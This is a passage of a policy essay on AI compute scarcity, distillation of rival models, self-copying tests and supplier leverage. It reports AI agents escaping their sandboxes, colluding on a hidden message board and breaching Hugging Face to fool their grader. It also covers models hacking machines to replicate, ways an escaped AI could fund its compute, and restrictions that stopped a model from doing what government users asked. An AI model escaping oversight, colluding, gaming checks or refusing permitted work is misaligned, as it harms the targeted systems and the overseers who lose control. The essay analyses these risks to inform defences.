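The argument so far applies when the model does its extra reasoning while working for users. A lab can also use that reasoning to train a better model, in which case most of the conclusions reverse.

The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its neural network could suggest a move immediately, but the program played much better when it also searched through thousands of possible continuations, which took far more computation. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games against itself using the search, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the search better, which produced better moves for training, and DeepMind repeated the cycle for 40 days.

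With search, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, about professional level. Training had enabled the program to do quickly much of what had required slow calculation, and it could use this ability in every later game with almost no extra computation.

A lab could try the same with a language model. The model would reason at length about a problem, the lab would keep the good answers, and a new model would learn to produce them without the long reasoning. The new model could then reason at length about harder problems. Reports suggest that OpenAI used o1 in a similar way to help train its successor, o3. It is unclear how far the cycle can go. Ord lists several ways it could stall, such as needing a larger model at every step, and noted in October 2025 that there was not yet evidence that any lab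 had made it work repeatedly for language models.

If it does work, the developer pays for the extra inference once and every instance afterwards is cheap. A hundredfold increase in compute then makes each of the 7 million digital workers more capable without changing their number. The first human-level systems could cost less than people from the start. There might also be less warning, because the EU's duties apply when a company puts a model on the market, and a lab could go through many rounds of improvement before anyone outside knew about them. Ord would therefore require labs to disclose what their internal models can do and what improvements they plan.

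The weights would also become more valuable to a thief, because they would contain the results of reasoning that the developer had already paid for. Two models might have the same abilities, one because it reasons for an hour over each answer and the other because it learned from a model that did. A thief would need a data centre to make much use of the first but might be able to run the second on a single server, so the second model's developer would have more reason to guard its weights.

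## Distillation: copying what a model can do without its weights

A company can get some of the benefit of a rival model's expensive reasoning without stealing its weights. It can buy the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of relying on this method, called distillation, to build their leading models.

### How a student learns from a teacher

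The rival first writes a large set of questions, or prompts, in the field it wants to improve. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and discards bad answers, for example by running any code to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For each token, the training procedure calculates

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote)

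and adjusts the student's weights to make the error smaller. If the student gave the teacher's token a 20% chance, the error is 1.6. At 60% it falls to 0.5.

Distillation originally meant a richer method, in which the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services give customers only the text, not these probabilities.

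A model can learn a great deal from another model's text alone. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. For comparison, it trained one of the small models by reinforcement learning instead, rewarding correct answers to problems the model attempted itself.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
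|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-weight student of R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| The same small model, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |

Imitation closed 78% of the gap between the self-taught model and R1 in mathematics, but only 43% in science. This may be because science questions depend more on factual knowledge, and the student has about a twentieth as many weights as R1 to store it in. DeepSeek could train the student on R1's full reasoning, whereas outsiders copying a model usually can't see its full reasoning.

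A student model can learn from far fewer examples if it already has most of the ability. Also in early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model on 1,000 solutions from Google's Gemini, which displayed its reasoning at the time. After training, the student solved 15 of 30 competition problems, up from 8.

Lambert reports many cases in which training on a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Superficial habits transfer easily, which is how Lambert's *How distillation is used today* explains Chinese models whose output identifies them as Claude.

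### The September 2026 advisory

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published their accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September. They allege that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from American models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They believe that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

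| Company | Period alleged | Models it allegedly used as teachers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 |

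The companies mostly wanted to copy reasoning, programming and the ability to work as an agent. According to the agencies, they bought access through cloud companies and through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. If an American company blocked one route, the buyers' software automatically switched to another.

The agencies describe methods in detail, but their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot don't explain how they identified the teacher models. Some of the details are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. One of Moonshot's alleged teachers, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that anyone can download. None of this disproves the main allegation, but it is a reason not to rely on every entry in the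 lists.

AI companies had published more specific evidence earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic cited internet addresses, shared payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

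OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

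None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry rejects the charges as groundless, calls distillation common practice and says that American companies distil Chinese models too. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports one such case, in which the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal, so the dispute is largely about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

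### How much of an open model's ability is borrowed

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. His team used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of training Olmo 3, so the two companies had enough data to improve their models substantially. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably a small experiment.

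Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial. It helps most at the start of fine-tuning, especially when a company enters a field where it has no good examples of its own. A long period of reinforcement learning follows, in which the student learns from what it did right or wrong in its own attempts, so a company can't buy those attempts from a teacher. It can use a teacher to grade them, as DeepSeek apparently did, but Lambert considers this messy and the strongest models too expensive for it. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, the share of a model's ability that comes from distillation should shrink.

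Lambert also disagrees with the advisory about Claude Fable 5. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to have had any effect on Kimi K3.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) also concludes that Chinese labs would not suffer greatly if they lost access to American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups, which have less data of their own than large technology companies. The labs' own engineering partly explains why the harm would be limited. For example, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November and says that a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion.

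There are two good reasons to think distillation matters more than this. First, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies short of compute are unlikely to find new methods faster than richer rivals, since those rivals made most of the important discoveries. If so, copying in some form probably helps Chinese labs stay close. Second, Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who blames the delay partly on better defences against distillation.

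A delay of a few months fits the view that distillation is a valuable shortcut. The agencies make the stronger claim that it is the core of these companies' work. If they are right, the improved defences should cause the companies much more serious trouble. It is too early to rule that out, and new American limits on chips will make the effect of the defences hard to isolate.

### Why a lock on the weights doesn't help

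Hardwired chips, encrypted files and guarded buildings protect a model's weights, but they don't stop customers from using the answers they buy as training data. A distiller needs far fewer tokens than a large service sells. Even 400 billion tokens is about 2% of the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's models produced each day in October 2025.

The price isn't much of an obstacle either. Fortune gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens, so a set of 20 billion tokens would cost $1 million and one of 400 billion would cost $20 million. Distillers can reduce the cost by sharing flat-rate subscriptions among many developers.

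Hardwired chips and enclaves on customers' premises can even help distillers, because the developer can't watch for distillation there. High running costs are the only form of scarcity that hinders distillation. If each answer took a hundred times as many tokens, the $1 million training set would cost $100 million. But a distiller would pay that only once, while honest customers would pay the higher price for every answer.

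### What the defences cost honest users

**Account checks.** Anthropic has tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers most often posed as them. These customers are also the least able to cope with paperwork and delay. Checks can also intrude on privacy. According to thenote.app's *Alibaba Bans Employees From Using Anthropic's Coding Tool Over Distillation Scandal*, Anthropic's programming tool attracted scrutiny for features that could identify users linked to China. The benefit of checks is limited because resellers quickly replace banned accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

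**Rate limits.** The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer can easily exceed that in a morning, so a limit low enough to stop such a campaign would make the product useless for ordinary work. Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, but a business that has just bought a subscription for its agents may do the same.

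**Hiding the reasoning.** A student model learns much less from a bare answer than from the steps that led to it. Lambert thinks this is probably why OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model from the start and Google later hid Gemini's. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for users to find where an answer went wrong. Distillers responded by asking the model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which was one way to extract reasoning. This change could also inconvenience developers whose programs shorten or correct that record for legitimate reasons.

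The agencies also advise companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Even an accurate detector would produce many such cases. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags one in a thousand honest ones. It would flag about 24,750 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. If some of those honest customers are hospitals or engineers, secretly giving them worse answers could be dangerous, and openly blocking the accounts would be safer.

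**Withholding the model.** A developer can stop selling direct access and offer the model only inside its own products, or only to approved customers. This is the most effective defence, but also the most expensive, because the developer loses revenue from the customers it turns away. Those customers also lose the model's benefits. Lambert doesn't expect any leading lab to stop selling direct access soon.

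### Whether safeguards pass to the student

Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. It reports no test of this, but the claim is plausible because a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals. The distiller chooses the prompts, and a company that asks the teacher a million programming questions will collect very few refusals.

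The closest experiment is from 2023, when researchers at Princeton and elsewhere trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on an OpenAI model's answers to everyday instructions. Llama 2 already had its own safety training, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16%, although the new training wasn't meant to remove its safeguards. The student model lost some of its own safeguards and didn't acquire the teacher's. Llama 2 is small and old by today's standards, and a company can repeat the safety training after distillation.

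Distillers can also copy restrictions on purpose. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Whether a student model has safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks therefore depends mainly on whether its developer wants them.

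Distillation sometimes also transfers hidden flaws. In a 2025 experiment, researchers made a teacher model favour owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, but usually only when teacher and student had started from the same weights. A Chinese lab that distils Claude into its own model should therefore be fairly safe from this effect, but a developer that distils its own large model into a smaller one may not be.

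### What protected weights can still delay

The accusations against the six companies concern purchased answers, and nobody has shown that they used stolen weights. The current lag of three to ten months between closed and open-weight models is therefore probably close to what it would be if weights were perfectly secure but answers were still sold. Better weight security would help prevent a theft that could cut the lag to days, but it wouldn't make the lag much longer than it is now. Restricting sales of answers might lengthen it, at least for abilities that are new and hard to learn without examples.

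Protecting a model's weights is more useful against people who can't train a model themselves. A criminal group that stole the weights of a leading model could run it immediately on a rented server, whereas training a good student model on billions of tokens of answers takes skilled engineers and many chips. If the weights are secure, such a group has to wait until a company with those resources publishes its own version.

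## A misaligned model that spreads: self-copying tests and the Hugging Face intrusion

Copies of a misaligned model are also misaligned, and their number can grow in two ways. The developer can run many copies without noticing the flaw, or the model can copy itself to machines the developer doesn't control. A shortage of chips limits both, but a lock on the weights affects only self-copying.

### One flaw in a million instances

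Suppose a developer runs a million instances, and training has a 1% chance of producing a model with a serious flaw. If every instance uses the same weights, there is a 99% chance that none is flawed and a 1% chance that all million are. If the developer instead trained a million models separately, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, about 10,000 would be flawed, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300.

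The expected number of flawed instances is 10,000 in both cases, but the danger depends on how many it takes to cause a disaster.

| Flawed instances needed for a disaster | Chance with identical copies | Chance with separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | About 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% | Practically zero |

Separate training is much safer in Karnofsky's scenario, where AIs with a shared aim overpower people by sheer numbers (bottom row). Identical copies are safer when one instance could carry out sabotage alone (top row).

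The real situation is between these extremes. Nobody trains a million leading models separately, and models trained on much the same text may share flaws. Instances of one model also get different tasks, so a flaw may show up in only some instances.

### Tests of self-copying

In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which divides self-copying into separate abilities: obtaining the model's own weights, installing itself on another machine, getting money or compute, and continuing to run when people try to remove it. Earlier tests had covered only some of these. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. Models struggled most with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

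Newer tests combine some of these steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a network of vulnerable computers. To succeed, an agent had to break into one, install a model there and start it with the same software and instructions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single older Nvidia chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were copying Qwen's weights, not their own. Their results therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, not whether either could get its own weights out of its developer's data centre.

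Air and colleagues also found that a new copy could go on to attack another machine. Whether such a chain grows depends on a simple product:

new copies per copy = machines attacked × share able to run the model × success rate

The chain grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At a 33% success rate, attacking four suitable machines is enough. But very few machines on the internet could run a model with a trillion weights. If only one in a thousand had the right chips, each copy would have to attack about 3,000 machines to make one new copy on average.

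*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models need so much computing power that their secret spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. It also examines how a model could replicate without moving any weights, by teaching a "child" model. This resembles distillation, so locking the parent's weights would not prevent it. The practical test used Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million weights.

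### How much compute a model at large could obtain

An escaped model could also pay for machines. In a 2024 analysis, METR found no decisive barrier to escaped AI agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. It estimated that a 5% share of one common type of online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could then rent chips through shell companies or buy gaming graphics cards.

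Each $100 million would pay for about 2,300 chips for a year at an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour. By Epoch AI's figures for a trillion-weight model, those chips could run roughly 4,000 to 28,000 instances, depending on request length. That is less than a thousandth of the 33 million or more agents that the world's chips could run, but that many agents would still make a large criminal organisation. Gaming cards would be a poor substitute for data-centre chips. Even compressed to four bits per weight, the model would take up 500 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least sixteen 32-gigabyte cards, linked by much slower connections.

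METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down such groups of machines if the agents hid them well. But it considered a specific test threshold for this threat less of a priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

A model might not need to leave its developer's computers to get more compute. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, a 2026 METR study concluded that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic could start small unauthorised deployments inside those companies.

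### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This is the most serious known case of misaligned agents acting together, and it did not require a model to copy itself.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had turned off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and wasn't supposed to be able to reach the internet or communicate with the other agents. But all the agents could fetch software from the same internal service. They found they could leave messages for one another there, and they used flaws in the service to reach the internet.

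OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

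About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found login details that people had accidentally made public, then exploited previously unknown flaws in the site's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the site's data-processing servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI (2026) at first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents expected the automatic grader to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

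Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause of the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and had sometimes unintentionally rewarded it for cheating. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

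### Shared weights and shared messages

The incident only partly fits the idea that copies of a model share its flaws. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. Most of the others may never have found the board.

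Some agents found the board and refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Identical weights made similar behaviour likely, but an agent's task and the messages it read also affected what it did. Another agent had hesitated over running unauthorised code until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Agents can also pass bad aims to a different model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in after reading the same board. On 19 July, agents running a third model found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service. Separately trained models would therefore no longer be independent if they could influence one another freely, and the right-hand column of the table depends on that independence.

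### How the companies contained it

Hugging Face detected the intruders, cut off their access by 13 July, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI did not yet know of its connection to the attack when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, and it asked only whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led it to discover the connection the next day, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and on 27 June staff who investigated an alert decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

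OpenAI controlled the machines running the research model, so it could shut the model down once it understood what had happened. By 23 July it had locked the weights and reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On 29 July it found one more version still running, which shows that a developer can lose track of a copy even when it holds all of them.

Hugging Face used an open-weight model in the clean-up. It first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in-house.

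There is no public evidence that the agents copied any model's weights. OpenAI's report mentions credentials, code and private data among the things they took. It does not mention weights, but it does not explicitly deny that they were taken. METR did not investigate the extent of the break-in. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. The largest stolen file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, far too small to hold a leading model's weights.

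The agents also had no obvious need for the weights. A sandbox runs the commands a model writes, while the model normally runs on other machines. OpenAI was already supplying thousands of instances and the compute to run them, so the agents could attack a company over the internet without moving their own weights.

### Which barriers would have mattered

Building the research model into a chip would not have prevented the attack, because the chip would have sent out the same commands. An enclave would have protected the weights from theft, but the approved machines would still have run the agents. A cap on outgoing data would probably have done little to stop the attack, because commands are so small.

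The SL5 draft's isolated research network would have been more useful. OpenAI's sandboxes could all reach a service that was connected to the internet. Without that connection, the agents could not have used a flaw in the service to reach Hugging Face.

High running costs might have helped too. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. If each agent had cost a hundred times as much, OpenAI might have launched hundreds instead of tens of thousands, and perhaps a dozen would have met on the board. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

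But one agent both found working login details and discovered the first way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, using a route to the internet that other agents had already opened. An agent with the necessary access can leak a hospital's records or sabotage a factory without any help, and preventing it from copying itself will not stop that.

Fewer instances mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of meeting an unusual situation that makes it do serious harm. With a million instances, at least one such event is almost certain in a given year. With 10,000, the chance is about 10%. A 10% risk may be acceptable if the harm is a deleted database, but not if it is an epidemic.

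Measures unrelated to copying look more promising. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when given the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Both figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but both measures are much cheaper than a new kind of chip.

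### When a scarce model is hard to switch off

Scarcity could also make a misaligned model more dangerous by making it harder to replace. The operator of an easily copied model can test a changed version on spare machines, keep an older version ready and replace the faulty one gradually. But if a city's hospitals all depend on one system that can't be copied off its machine, switching it off means the hospitals lose the service.

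The operator should switch the system off when

chance of serious harm × cost of that harm > cost of losing the service

Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion and each day without the system costs $50 million. If a replacement takes ten days to arrive, shutting down costs $500 million, which makes financial sense only once the chance of harm reaches 5%. If a replacement is ready within an hour, shutting down costs about $2 million and makes financial sense once the chance reaches about 0.02%. A model trying to avoid shutdown would therefore benefit from being slow to replace, even if it never copied itself.

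OpenAI's research model did not pose this problem, because only a small number of staff used it. Even so, the company paused other training while it improved security, and it reported significant costs and delays. Stopping a model that millions of people relied on would be much harder.

Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Having those means would not reduce the harm caused by the loss of service.

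But people may depend less on a scarce model, because there is not enough of it to put into every hospital. Operators can also have a weaker substitute ready. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an emergency by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run on their own machines. For most companies, this would mean an open-weight model.

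## Who gains bargaining power: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the US rule on rented chips

A customer with a substitute model ready can cope if its usual one has to be shut down, and it can refuse its supplier's terms. In two disputes in 2026, bargaining power depended on how good the substitutes were. The US military wanted to use Anthropic's Claude without the company's limits but relied on Anthropic for new versions. Chinese AI companies wanted more advanced chips than they could buy or make at home, and the United States moved to stop them from renting those chips abroad.

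A customer benefits most from holding a copy of a model while changing suppliers. Suppose an agency gets $100 million of benefit a year from one model and could get $80 million from a rival's, but needs six months and $30 million to switch. If it can run its old copy in the meantime, leaving costs it $40 million in the first year. If the supplier can cut it off at once, leaving costs $90 million, and the agency will accept much worse terms to avoid that loss.

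### What the Pentagon demanded

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

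In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, because compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would imply that the Pentagon needed a company it was also threatening to label too dangerous to buy from.

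Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, though the formal designation that followed was narrower.

The Pentagon's own spending gave it little leverage. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. A government can put this kind of pressure on a supplier even if it buys very little from it, because many other companies want government work.

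The Pentagon also had worries. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander could still reasonably wonder whether the company would object to the next one.

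### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin's ruling on 27 August concerned the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found that the government had broken that law, unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and denied the company a chance to respond first. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

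Some of the evidence came from Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objected to the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

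The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law with broader wording. That law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

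Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

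Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to catch deliberate, deceptive sabotage and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is automatically a risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, quotes this warning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

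Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court found that it acted because the company refused a contract term.

For now the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department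 of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government panel decisions in three major cases since 2018.

### What a copy gave the buyer

The Pentagon was in a much stronger position than an ordinary Claude customer. Once Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not see the questions, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's two limits on military use were only promises in a contract. By contrast, in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

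| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer block a request as it arrives? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the developer cut off a running model? | Yes | No | No |
| What limits its use? | Contract, training and live safeguards | Contract and training | Licence terms, and training that users can undo |
| Who provides the next version? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Any developer that publishes one |

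The last row is the basis of the appeals court's argument. A copy protects its holder against being cut off today but gives no right to next year's model, and newer models soon outperform older ones. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo in early December matched the best closed models of early June. If the Pentagon had kept using a copy of Claude from early March, by December it could have downloaded, for free, an American model that was better, at least on general tests.

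The majority was therefore right that a buyer with its own copy still depends on the supplier. But the same comparison shows that this dependence is limited. A military that relied entirely on open-weight American models would have been about six months behind in December, but would never have had to accept a supplier's conditions. That lag might be tolerable for paperwork but much less so for cyber operations, where a few months can matter a lot.

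There is also a dispute over whether a buyer can check a new version before relying on it. Government lawyers told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter the model in advance to reflect its own moral views. Lin noted that cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained in its evidence why this was not enough. Testing should catch a model that refuses ordinary military work. It could easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but this is equally true of other companies' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI systems.

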